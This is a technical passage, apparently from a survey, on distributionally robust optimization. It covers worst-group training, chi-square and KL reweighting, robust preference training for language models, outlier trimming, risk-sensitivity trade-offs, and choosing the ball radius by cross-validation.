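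Wrong group labels usually lower the measured sensitivity, as merging groups does. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of examples get random group labels, drawn in proportion to the groups' shares, each measured group risk is $(1-\epsilon)R_s+\epsilon R$, so the sensitivity is multiplied by $1-\epsilon$. With a fifth of the labels randomized, A's sensitivity term at $\delta=0.5$ falls from 5.2 points to 4.2. Errors that aren't random can be worse, for example if the cases hardest to classify are also most often assigned to the wrong group.

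Without group labels, a modeller can fall back on free reweighting with a continuous loss. Duchi and Namkoong simulated a regression problem in which a hidden minority made up 10% of 1,000 training examples. Their robust models had a lower loss on the minority than models trained on average loss, but a higher average loss. A benchmark method given the groups and their true regression coefficients did better still on the minority, but had a worse average loss. Group labels for even a small test set would let a modeller check whether free reweighting had the same effect on real data.

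## Networks that fit their training data

The linear classifiers in Hu and colleagues' experiments make errors on their training data, but a large neural network can often fit every training example almost perfectly. If every training loss is close to zero, the average loss is also close to zero however the examples are weighted. On the training data, the ordinary risk and the sensitivity term are then both close to zero, and so is the worst-case risk at every radius.

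The same network may still do much worse on some groups than on others on new data. Suppose it classifies all its training examples correctly but has classifier A's error rates on new examples from the three groups. Its group-level worst-case error is then zero on the training data at every radius, but rises from 9% to 30% on new data as the radius grows.

The adversary's weights can stay unequal as the losses shrink. At a fixed radius, dividing every loss by 1,000 leaves the chi-square weights unchanged. But these weights multiply gradients that are almost zero, so they have little effect. In the penalty form, where the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is fixed instead of the radius, the weights do approach 1.

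### Regularization and early stopping

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured this effect in three tasks where a misleading cue usually predicts the label. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and 1,387 of the 162,770 examples are blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

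They fine-tuned standard networks with average-loss training and with worst-group training, then repeated the comparison with two ways of preventing a perfect fit. One was a much stronger *L2 penalty*, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss. They raised the multiplier from 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. The other was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. The table gives accuracy in percent, with average-loss training before the arrow and worst-group training after it.

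| Setting | Dataset | Worst group, training data | Worst group, test data | Average, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100 → 100 | 60.0 → 76.9 | 97.3 → 97.4 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 → 100 | 41.1 → 41.1 | 94.8 → 94.7 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 → 99.0 | 65.7 → 66.4 | 82.5 → 82.0 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 → 97.5 | 21.3 → 84.6 | 95.7 → 96.6 |
| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4 → 93.4 | 37.8 → 86.7 | 95.8 → 93.5 |
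| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 → 74.2 | 6.7 → 86.0 | 93.8 → 93.2 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 → 85.1 | 25.0 → 88.3 | 94.6 → 91.8 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 → 83.3 | 66.0 → 77.7 | 82.8 → 81.4 |

When a network can't fit all its training data, the training objective determines which examples it gets wrong. Average-loss training concentrates the errors in small groups, so stronger regularization by itself lowers their accuracy. Worst-group training keeps their training accuracy high, and most of that accuracy carries over to new data.

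Sagawa and colleagues conclude that worst-group training gives no improvement when training losses vanish. Their results on CelebA and MultiNLI fit this conclusion, but on Waterbirds worst-group training raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points under standard settings. Comparisons under the strongest penalties also exaggerate the benefit of worst-group training, because those penalties damage the average-loss model. In a wider search that tuned each method separately, worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for average-loss training, 88.0% for sampling all groups equally often and 91.4% for worst-group training. On CelebA the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Equal sampling, which gives each group a fixed weight, therefore achieved most of the gain on these two datasets. On MultiNLI it did worse than average-loss training, at 64.8% against 66.4%, while worst-group training reached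 77.7%.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test data. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

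### Why different weights can lead to the same model

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that many reweighting methods end at the same solution as average-loss training. Their results cover fixed weights and weights that change during training, including those from most kinds of distributionally robust optimization.

For example, suppose a model predicts $\theta\cdot x$ and has two training examples, with features $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ and a target of 1 for both. Many parameter settings fit both examples exactly, including $(0,0,1)$ and $(1,1,0)$. With squared loss, each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of each feature vector to the parameters. Weighting the examples changes only the multiples. Starting from zero, any weighting that brings both losses to zero therefore reaches the same solution, $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$,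 which is one third of the sum of the two feature vectors.

The general theorem covers linear models whose training examples have linearly independent features. Zhai and colleagues illustrated it with six images of digits, five 0s and one 1. Average-loss training, equal weighting of the two groups and worst-group training all converged to the same parameters.

For the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit as the loss approaches zero, so the theorem concerns their direction. Regardless of the example weights, that direction approaches the classifier with the largest *margin*, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. The proof requires every example's weight to stay above some positive level. At radii where the simple split is no longer exact, a chi-square adversary can violate this condition by giving some examples zero weight.

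For squared loss, Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. They also show that a weak L2 penalty makes little difference. If the regularized network's training risk is below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most a multiple of $\sqrt\varepsilon$, apart from an error that vanishes as the width grows. The weights matter only if the penalty is strong enough to worsen the fit noticeably, as it was in the experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA.

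The theorems assume that training runs to convergence and that the network's internal features hardly change. Ordinary networks change their features, so reweighting may lead them to a different solution even when they fit the data perfectly. This could explain the gain on Waterbirds under standard settings.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) supports the distinction between the early stages and the end of training. It reports an experiment with a small network trained on four classes of digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With equal weights, the network could tell the two large classes apart by step 40 but didn't start to tell the two small ones apart until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it improved on all four classes together by step 70.

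They explain this with a simplified two-layer model. If each large class has $R$ times as many examples as each small class, the model learns the difference between two large classes about $\sqrt R$ times as fast as the difference between two small ones. Weights proportional to the inverse square root of class size make the two speeds equal. These weights don't change the final predictions, so early stopping can preserve an effect of the weights that longer training would remove.

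Stopping early is not a general solution, however. Zhai and colleagues cite benchmark studies in which robust methods rarely beat average-loss training on real applications, even with early stopping. Starting from an already trained model does not always help either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied worst-group training to trained classifiers and improved average group accuracy on most datasets. It suggests that in the other cases the losses were already so low that the updates were negligible.

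### Language models

Language models trained on large collections of text keep a substantial training loss, because several words can usually follow the same passage and no model can predict the next one with certainty. If two continuations are equally likely, the lowest possible average loss is $\log 2\approx0.69$. The ordinary risk and the sensitivity term therefore both stay above zero, and the radius still affects the worst-case risk. As with blurry scans, though, the adversary may put more weight on text whose loss no model can reduce.

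Fine-tuning on a small dataset is closer to the image experiments. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to label 1,268 sentences from messages between patients and clinicians. The groups were nine kinds of communication, such as giving information or sharing a decision. Standard worst-group training lowered the three smaller models' F1 score, which combines missed and false labels, by an average of 1.9 points on the main labels. Their method averages each group's loss over time and raises the weight only of groups that remain difficult. It improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 1.1 points and on standard worst-group training by 2.2 points, averaged over main labels and sublabels.

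The new method's average group loss on validation data was 21.3% below that of ordinary fine-tuning and 14.8% below that of standard worst-group training. Standard worst-group training must therefore have reduced both the loss and F1 relative to ordinary fine-tuning, which is another example of the mismatch between a surrogate and the final measure. Stronger regularization narrowed the range of group losses from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. Fodeh and colleagues call this a roughly twofold reduction, but the width of the range fell by only a third, from 0.12 to 0.08.

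Changing the groups as the model improves can also keep the weights useful. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by how often the model currently solves them and trains more on groups that remain hard. On Qwen3 models, this increased the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by up to 13.13% over a standard reinforcement-learning method.

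Training on human preferences can still drive losses toward zero. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers by increasing a margin $M$, which measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-M})$, so with one fixed label per pair, a larger margin always lowers the loss. Group-robust preference optimization, as *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) defines it, applies worst-group training to such losses, and it can have the same problem if the model fits every pair.

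When the labels themselves are uncertain, there is no longer an incentive to keep increasing the margin. *TPO* lets an adversary alter the preference probability for each pair and proves that the best margin is then finite. For example, if the label may be reversed with probability 0.1, the expected loss is lowest, at about 0.33, when $M=\log9\approx2.2$, and rises for larger margins.

### Robust preference training with KL and chi-square balls

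Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, add ambiguity sets to REBEL, a method that turns preference training into a regression. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ writes two answers, $a^1$ and $a^2$, to each prompt $x$, and a reward model $r$ scores them. The new model $\pi_\theta$ then minimizes

$$\ell=\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^1|x)}{\pi_t(a^1|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^2|x)}{\pi_t(a^2|x)}\right]-\big[r(x,a^1)-r(x,a^2)\big]\right)^2,$$

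where $\eta$ sets how far the model moves in response to a difference in reward. At the start of a round, $\pi_\theta=\pi_t$ and the loss is just the squared difference between the two scores. Each round therefore begins with new losses, even if the model fitted the previous round's answers well.

The adversary reweights individual pairs of answers, not groups of users or prompts. At first, it gives more weight to the pairs whose scores differ most, and later in the round to those that the regression fits worst.

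The KL version gives each pair a weight proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$ and keeps the temperature $\tau$ fixed. This is the penalty form, so the radius is not fixed. It is about $V/(2\tau^2)$ by the small-ball approximation, so it changes with the variance $V$ of the losses in each batch.

The chi-square version does take a radius, $\rho$, and minimizes

$$\min_c\left\{c+\sqrt{2\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\max(\ell_i-c,0)^2}\right\}.$$

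This formula is wrong for the divergence that Sahu and Wells define, which has no factor of one half. The correct multiplier is $\sqrt{1+\rho}$, so the two multipliers agree only at $\rho=1$. If $\rho$ is larger than 0.5, the formula gives the worst-case risk for a radius of $2\rho-1$. If $\rho$ is smaller than 0.5, the expression falls without limit as $c$ decreases. The code searches a finite list of values for $c$, so it always returns the lowest one. The radius then scales all the weights by the same factor. Sahu and Wells do not report their values of $\rho$ and $\tau$ or say how they chose them.

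In their first test, they trained GPT-2, a small language model, with a reward that was 10% anger and 90% fear. They then tested it on 64 new prompts, varying the reward mixture from all anger to all fear. The reward fell steadily for ordinary DPO and REBEL as the mixture moved away from the training mixture. Chi-square REBEL was the most stable. In a second test, the robust versions also did better on three objectives that were not part of the training reward.

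In the third test, they trained two Llama models on one set of prompts and evaluated them on human preference pairs from another dataset. A "win" means training increased the model's preference for the answer people chose over the one they rejected.

| Method | Wins, 1B model | Wins, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| DPO with KL weights | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
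| REBEL with KL weights | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| REBEL with chi-square weights | 77.3% | 78.0% |

The reported uncertainties are between 1.0 and 1.6 points, so the gains over REBEL are probably real but the difference between KL and chi-square may not be. This measure compares the probabilities of existing answers and does not show whether people prefer what the models write.

These results also don't test the ball's guarantee. Changing the reward mixture gives the same pair of answers a new score difference, but the adversary can only change how often each existing combination of answers and scores appears. The experiments support the method as regularization, but they don't show which radius would cover a given change in preferences.

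### When high losses are errors

Sahu and Wells allow for noise in the reward scores, but a noisy score can produce a large regression error and therefore a large weight. The same problem affects any method that gives more weight to high losses. Suppose 88% of examples have a loss of 0.1, a difficult 10% have a loss of 1, and the remaining 2% are mislabelled and have a loss of 3. The mislabelled examples then account for two thirds of the variance. At a chi-square radius of 0.5, the adversary roughly doubles the weight of the difficult examples but multiplies the weight of the mislabelled ones by five.

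In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how outliers affect robust training on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Robust training without group labels was less accurate and less stable than average-loss training. They then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in five rounds, each time fitting an average-loss model and discarding the 200 examples with the highest loss. After this, robust training became accurate and stable. When they reversed 20% of the remaining labels, it became much worse again, while average-loss training changed only slightly. The test with reversed labels is the clearer evidence, because the removal probably discarded some difficult but correct examples too.

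Their remedy, DORO, sorts the losses in each training batch, trims the highest fraction $\varepsilon$, and applies the robust objective to the rest. In the example above, trimming 2% removes the wrong labels and raises the difficult group's share of the worst mixture from 21% to 32%. If those labels had been correct, trimming would have removed the examples most in need of attention.

The next table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent. CivilComments is a collection of online comments, and the task is to detect toxic language.

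| Dataset | Average-loss | Chi-square | Chi-square with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3 / 68.8 | 67.9 / 67.3 | 69.6 / 69.2 |
| CelebA | 95.0 / 53.9 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 82.2 / 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 92.0 / 64.6 | 90.1 / 65.6 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

With chi-square, trimming clearly helped on COMPAS, but the worst-group gains on the other two datasets were within the reported uncertainty. With CVaR, trimming raised worst-group accuracy by 5.7 points on CelebA and 4.1 on CivilComments. Chi-square training lowered average accuracy on CelebA by more than 11 points, with or without trimming.

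The trimming fraction must be chosen as well as the radius. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was highest at $\varepsilon=0.005$ and declined at larger fractions. Training did not need group labels, but Zhai and colleagues used them in the validation data to select their models. None of the selection rules they tried without group labels was satisfactory.

Zhai and colleagues prove that, for losses with enough finite moments, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of bad data can cause an error that no method can avoid. This error is close to order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ for chi-square, compared with order $\varepsilon$ for CVaR. The square root in the chi-square split magnifies rare errors in the same way. DORO's algorithm may not get the error down to this limit. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the algorithm has no convergence guarantee and that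 its filtering can fail even when estimating a mean.

If wrong labels are the main concern, a modeller can minimize the expected loss over the ball instead of maximizing it, as *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) does. For a small chi-square ball, the objective becomes $R-\sqrt{\delta V}$. This gives less weight to high-loss examples, which include mislabelled ones but also any correctly labelled minority on which the model does badly. The losses alone can't distinguish the two cases, so choosing whether to minimize or maximize requires some trusted labels or other knowledge of the data.

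## How the radius trades accuracy for robustness

For a chi-square ball, a model's worst-case risk is $R+\sqrt\delta\,S$ as long as no weight is negative, where $R$ is the ordinary risk and the sensitivity $S=\sqrt V$ is the standard deviation of the model's losses. Reducing $S$ by one unit therefore lowers the worst-case risk if it raises the ordinary risk by less than $\sqrt\delta$. This limit is 0.1 at $\delta=0.01$ and 0.71 at the radius of 0.5 in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

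Classifier A, with an error rate of 9%, has a sensitivity of 7.35 points. Classifier B errs on 9.6% and has a sensitivity of 2.94 points. Choosing B costs 0.6 points of risk and removes 4.4 points of sensitivity, which is 0.136 points of risk for each point of sensitivity. B is therefore the better choice once $\sqrt\delta$ exceeds 0.136, which gives the crossover radius found earlier, about 0.0185. In general, a model with risk $R_2$ and sensitivity $S_2$ overtakes one with lower risk $R_1$ and higher sensitivity $S_1$ when

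$$\delta>\left(\frac{R_2-R_1}{S_1-S_2}\right)^2 .$$

The radius at which the less sensitive model becomes the better choice grows with the square of the gap in ordinary risk, so doubling that gap quadruples the radius if the gap in sensitivity stays the same. If B erred on 10.2%, its worst-case risk would fall below A's once the radius passed 0.074. A model with both lower ordinary risk and lower sensitivity has the lower worst-case risk at every radius where the formula is exact.

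The rule fails if the threshold lies beyond the range in which the split is exact. For example, a classifier that errs on 31% of every group has zero sensitivity, and its worst-case risk is higher than A's at every radius, because no mixture of the groups can raise A's error above 30%. Yet the rule gives a threshold of 8.96, beyond which this classifier should have the lower worst-case risk.

### The risk-sensitivity frontier

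Training a model at each of many radii and plotting each model's ordinary risk against its sensitivity gives the *risk-sensitivity frontier*. The curve starts at the average-loss model, which has the lowest risk. As long as the split is exact, increasing the radius either moves the trained model towards lower sensitivity and higher risk or leaves it where it is. Where the curve is smooth, its slope at the model trained with radius $\delta$ is $-\sqrt\delta$, so a further small reduction in sensitivity raises ordinary risk by about $\sqrt\delta$ times that reduction.

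A model on the curve is *efficient* if no available model improves on one measure without being worse on the other. Gotoh and colleagues show that robust solutions are nearly efficient. They are not always exactly efficient, because the worst-case risk generally equals ordinary risk plus a multiple of sensitivity only to leading order.

For chi-square, the trained model is exactly efficient whenever none of its own weights is negative. The worst-case risk of any model is at most the sum $R+\sqrt\delta\,S$, and for the trained model the two are equal. A model with a lower sum would therefore have a lower worst-case risk, and training would have chosen it instead. A set that mixes the original distribution with its worst tail always gives efficient solutions if sensitivity is defined as the CVaR minus the mean.

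KL can select an inefficient model because its worst-case risk also depends on skewness. Classifier C, from the section on other divergences, has the same risk and standard deviation as A but less skewness. If C's error rate in groups 2 and 3 rises from 18% to 18.1%, A has slightly lower risk and standard deviation. But at a KL radius of 0.5, C still has the lower worst-case risk, 16.3% against 18.4%.

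Some efficient models do not minimize any weighted sum of risk and sensitivity. Suppose classifier D has an ordinary risk of 9.4% and a sensitivity of 5.5 points. It has lower risk than B and lower sensitivity than A, so neither A nor B is better on both measures. But at the radius where A and B tie, both score 10.0% and D scores 10.15%. D also scores worse than A at smaller radii and worse than B at larger ones. On the plot, D lies above the line from A to B, and minimizing a weighted sum can only find points on the lower edge of the convex hull. With a short list of models, the choice therefore jumps from A to B as the radius grows.

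For error rates by group, skipping D matters little, because a system that randomly assigns 58% of cases to A and the other 42% to B does better than D, with a risk of 9.25% and a sensitivity of 5.5 points.

### First-order gains and second-order costs

Switching between A and B to reduce sensitivity raises the average loss by a fixed amount. When a model's parameters can vary continuously, the first reductions in sensitivity barely raise the average loss. Gotoh and colleagues derived this for the penalty form. They also call their parameter $\delta$, but it is the reciprocal of the penalty coefficient $\lambda$, not a radius. Here it is written $\gamma=1/\lambda$, so $\gamma=0$ gives average-loss training and a larger $\gamma$ gives more robustness.

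They write the problem in terms of rewards and assume that

- the reward is a smooth, strictly concave function of the decision, which for a loss means smooth and strictly convex;
- the divergence has a smooth generator with $f''(1)>0$;
- the examples are independent draws from $P$, and there are many of them;
- $\gamma$ is small.

Let $\theta_0$ be the model with the lowest ordinary risk on $P$. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\theta_0$, and let $c$ be the covariance there between the loss and its gradient. As the section on other divergences found, the robust objective is approximately $R+\gamma V/(2f''(1))$. The gradient of $V$ is $2c$, so setting the gradient of the objective to zero gives

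$$\theta(\gamma)=\theta_0-\frac{\gamma}{f''(1)}H^{-1}c+o(\gamma).$$

Robust training thus adds a bias proportional to $\gamma$. The effects of this shift on the two measures are

$$V(\theta(\gamma))\approx V(\theta_0)-\frac{2\gamma}{f''(1)}\,c^\top H^{-1}c,\qquad R(\theta(\gamma))\approx R(\theta_0)+\frac{\gamma^2}{2f''(1)^2}\,c^\top H^{-1}c .$$

The variance of the outcome falls in proportion to $\gamma$, while the mean worsens only in proportion to $\gamma^2$. Because $\theta_0$ minimizes the ordinary risk, the gradient of that risk is zero there, and a short step hardly raises it. The variance usually has a nonzero gradient at $\theta_0$, so the same step reduces it noticeably.

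A small example allows exact calculation. A quantity $Z$ is 0 in 80% of cases and 10 in the other 20%, and a model predicts one number $\theta$ with squared loss. Then

$$R(\theta)=16+(\theta-2)^2,\qquad V(\theta)=64\,(5-\theta)^2 .$$

Minimizing the average loss on $P$ gives $\theta=2$, with losses of 4 and 64. Raising $\theta$ from there makes the two losses more equal. For the chi-square penalty, the robust objective is $R+\gamma V/4$, which is smallest at $\theta=2+48\gamma/(1+16\gamma)$.

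| $\gamma$ | Best $\theta$ | Ordinary risk | Variance | Equivalent radius $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 16.00 | 576 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 2.22 | 16.05 | 494 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 2.41 | 16.17 | 428 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 3.85 | 19.41 | 85 | 0.213 |
| 1 | 4.82 | 23.97 | 2 | 0.498 |

At $\gamma=0.01$, the variance has fallen by 26% and the ordinary risk has risen by 1%. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.005 to 0.01 nearly doubles the fall in variance, from 82 to 148, but makes the increase in risk about 3.5 times as large.

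With a fixed radius $\delta$ instead of a penalty, the best model is $\theta=2+4\sqrt\delta$ until the two losses become equal at $\delta=0.5625$. Its ordinary risk is $16+16\delta$ and its sensitivity is $24-32\sqrt\delta$, so a small ball reduces sensitivity in proportion to $\sqrt\delta$ and raises ordinary risk in proportion to $\delta$.

If the loss and its gradient are uncorrelated at $\theta_0$, then $c=0$ and neither effect appears at this order. This happens, for example, in correctly specified linear regression with symmetric noise, the earlier case where worst-case and ordinary training agree.

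### When a little robustness improves the mean

No robust model can have a lower ordinary risk than $\theta_0$. But a modeller with $n$ examples can't find $\theta_0$ exactly. The fitted model varies from sample to sample, and because the risk curves upwards on both sides of its minimum, this variation raises the risk on average. Gotoh and colleagues express the average over samples as

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\hat\theta_\gamma)]\approx R(\theta(\gamma))+\frac{1}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Xi(\gamma)\,H(\gamma)\big),$$

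where $\hat\theta_\gamma$ is the model fitted to the sample, $\Xi(\gamma)/n$ is the covariance of its parameters, and $H(\gamma)$ is the curvature of the risk at $\theta(\gamma)$. They attribute the second term to Jensen's inequality. Robustness changes it in proportion to $\gamma/n$, and the change can go either way. If the term shrinks, then for a small enough $\gamma$ the saving exceeds the second-order cost of the bias, and the robust model has the lower average loss on fresh data from $P$.

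In the example, the curvature is constant, so the only question is whether robustness makes the fitted $\theta$ vary less. With 20% of cases at 10, it makes $\theta$ vary slightly more, and average-loss training has the lowest expected risk. With 30% at 10, the excess risk over the best possible model is approximately

$$\frac{21}{n}(1-26\gamma)+(42\gamma)^2 .$$

A little robustness now helps. With 100 examples, the best $\gamma$ is about 0.0015, which reduces the excess of 0.21 by about 0.004, or 2%. With 1,000 examples, the excess is 0.021 and the best $\gamma$ reduces it by about 0.00004. As the number of examples $n$ grows, the best $\gamma$ and the excess both shrink like $1/n$, while the reduction shrinks like $1/n^2$.

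The same pattern holds in general. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, derive the $1/n^2$ rate (SAA, or sample average approximation, is their name for average-loss training). For problems where robustness makes the mean worse, they propose using a negative $\gamma$, which reweights the data to make the decision look better instead of worse.

One experiment simulated a shop that buys items at 9 and sells them at 10, using 5,000 datasets of 30 demand figures each. None of the robust orders earned more on average than the ordinary solution, which earned 189, while a slightly optimistic order earned 193. But optimism moves along the frontier towards higher variance. Near $\gamma=0$ the increase is first-order, as is the reduction from robustness, and in this experiment it was large. A modeller who wants protection against shift would therefore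 get a 2% higher mean only by increasing the variance, which the ball was meant to control.

The evidence from real data is equally modest. In earlier tests by Gotoh and colleagues, the best robust model improved the mean by about 1% on breast-cancer data, and no robust portfolio improved the mean.

### What Lam's theorem rules out

A stronger negative result appeared within a day or so of the first version of that paper. Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, considers any method that reduces to average-loss training when its tuning parameter is zero. Such methods include penalties on parameter size, f-divergence balls and some Wasserstein balls. Lam measures success by the *optimality gap*, the ordinary risk of the fitted model minus that of $\theta_0$, with both evaluated on the distribution that supplied the data.

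For a divergence ball, the argument has three steps. First, the fitted parameters differ from $\theta_0$ by a random error of order $1/\sqrt n$ plus a bias of $\sqrt\delta\,k$, where $k$ is a fixed vector. (Lam's formula for $k$ leaves out a factor of $\sqrt2$, which does not affect the theorem.) Second, the risk is approximately quadratic near $\theta_0$. If the radius shrinks so that $n\delta$ approaches $a^2$, then $n$ times the gap approaches

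$$\tfrac12Y^\top HY+\tfrac12a^2\,k^\top Hk+a\,k^\top HY,$$

where $Y$ is a normal random vector with mean zero. The first term alone is the gap for average-loss training. Third, the other two terms can only do harm. The second is a positive constant, and the third averages zero whatever the value of the first, so it adds spread without lowering the mean. The average-loss gap is therefore preferable to anyone who wants small gaps and dislikes uncertainty about them. Lam states this as *second-order stochastic dominance*: the expected value of every non-decreasing convex function of the gap is at least as low for average-loss training.

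If the radius shrinks faster than $1/n$, the ball makes no difference at this order. If it shrinks more slowly, the bias dominates and the gap is of a larger order than for average-loss training. If it shrinks at exactly the rate $1/n$, which Duchi and Namkoong use, bias and variance both matter.

In the example with 20% of cases at 10, the average gap is about $16/n$ for average-loss training and $16/n+16\delta$ for robust training. With $\rho=5$, $\delta=10/n$ and the robust gap is $176/n$, eleven times as large. For 1,000 examples, the gap is 0.176 instead of 0.016. This increase of 0.16 is only 1% of the ordinary risk, while sensitivity falls by 13%.

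The theorem rules out an improvement of order $1/n$ in the gap, under these conditions:

- the problem is smooth;
- the number of parameters stays fixed as the sample grows;
- the radius shrinks to zero;
- $k^\top Hk$ is not zero.

This result does not exclude savings of order $1/n^2$ like the one calculated above. Statisticians have long known that ridge regression, which penalizes the squared size of the coefficients, can reduce the expected error of a linear model. Lam explains that this gain is too small to appear in the leading term and is also small compared with the random effect on any single dataset. In the example with 30% at 10 and $n = 100$, the best $\gamma$ lowers the risk by 0.004 on average, but typically moves it up or down by about 0.06 on one sample.

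Gotoh and colleagues point out that Lam's expansion treats the random part of the solution as independent of the tuning parameter. This assumption excludes the main way robustness can improve the mean. They still expect the theorem to hold without it, because the omitted effect vanishes in the limit, so the two papers agree about large samples.

Neither result is conclusive for a neural network with more parameters than examples, where reducing overfitting may matter much more. Lam's theorem also does not cover performance after a distribution shift. A ball with a fixed radius normally increases the risk on $P$ by an amount that more data will not remove, so it has to be justified by better performance on other distributions.

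### Large radii

The small-parameter expansion does not extend to large radii, and Gotoh and colleagues say so. Their experiments suggest that the returns diminish: the mean worsens faster and faster while the variance has less left to lose. The quadratic example behaves the same way. Its frontier is

$$R=16+\frac{(24-S)^2}{64}.$$

Cutting the sensitivity from 24 to 20.8 raises the ordinary risk by 0.16. Cutting it from 3.2 to zero raises the ordinary risk by 2.24, or 14 times as much. At $\delta=0.5625$ both losses are 25, so the risk no longer depends on the mix of cases. The sensitivity is then zero and a larger radius has no further effect, but the ordinary risk is 56% above its minimum.

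When a model's risk unavoidably differs between groups, its worst-case risk stops rising with the radius once the worst group has all the weight. The ordinary risk then no longer affects which model training selects. At radius 9, B's worst-case risk is 18%, so worst-case training replaces B with a classifier that errs on 17.9% of every group. This lowers the worst-case risk by 0.1 points but almost doubles the ordinary error rate, from 9.6% to 17.9%.

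Robustness can also raise ordinary risk substantially well before saturation, as in the inventory problem described earlier, from the 2026 revision of *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*. The table gives Gotoh and colleagues' results, with the radius converted to the scale used here.

| Radius $\delta$ | Expected profit | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 211 |
| 0.228 | 10.3 | 190 |
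| 3.4 | 3.3 | 186 |

The first step lowers expected profit by 22% and sensitivity by 10%. The paper's text gives the reduction in sensitivity as 7.7%, which does not match its figures. The second step lowers expected profit by another 7.0 and sensitivity by only 4 units. Each unit of sensitivity removed lowers profit by about 0.14 in the first step and 1.75 in the second, so most of the available protection comes from the smaller ball.

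Gotoh and colleagues treat a steep frontier as a property of the problem that changing the radius can't alter. Different prices, costs or contracts might make it flatter. Suppose the shop pays its supplier a fee in advance for the right to return unsold items at 0.75 each. The refunds are largest when sales are poor, so they offset some of the high costs. If the fee equals the expected refund, an order of 44 still has an expected profit of 3.3, but its sensitivity falls from 186 to 178. That is twice the reduction from the second step in the table, without lowering expected profit, although a real supplier would probably charge more than the expected refund.

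## Choosing the radius by cross-validation

The risk-sensitivity frontier shows how much ordinary risk rises with each reduction in sensitivity, but a modeller has to estimate it from limited data. At the end of their 2018 paper, Hu and colleagues suggest estimating both quantities by cross-validation, so that users can raise the training radius until the balance suits their purpose. They did not test this idea. Their experiments kept the radius at 0.5 and used five-fold cross-validation only to choose the strength of the regularization penalty.

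The main test shows why the radius needs tuning. A user who could accept a rise of at most two points in ordinary error would have had to reject group reweighting on every dataset except Phishing, without knowing whether a smaller radius would have kept the rise within that limit.

### From a grid of radii to a curve

For a chi-square ball and known groups, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Choose a grid of training radii that includes zero. Even steps in $\sqrt\delta$ work better than even steps in $\delta$, because the sensitivity term grows with the square root.
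2. Split each group at random into $K$ parts, usually five, and combine one part from every group to make each fold.
3. For each radius, fit $K$ models, omitting a different fold each time, and record each model's losses on the omitted fold.
4. For each radius, pool the recorded losses and compute the mean $\hat R_s$ for each group.
5. Compute both terms, where $\hat p_s$ is the share of group $s$:

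$$\hat R=\sum_s\hat p_s\hat R_s,\qquad \hat S=\sqrt{\sum_s\hat p_s(\hat R_s-\hat R)^2}.$$

6. Repeat with new random folds, average the results, and plot $\hat R$ against $\hat S$.
7. Select a radius and refit the model on all the data.

The recorded loss should be the one that matters when the model is used. For a classifier this is usually the error rate, since a lower worst-case surrogate loss does not always mean fewer errors, as the results on Satimage showed. The groups are also essential, because with error rates a free adversary's sensitivity term depends only on $\hat R$.

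A grid of 28 radii with five folds requires 140 fits. Tuning five regularization strengths at the same time raises this to 700, but the CelebA results showed that the radius and regularization strength interact. With a large network, a single validation set may have to replace the folds.

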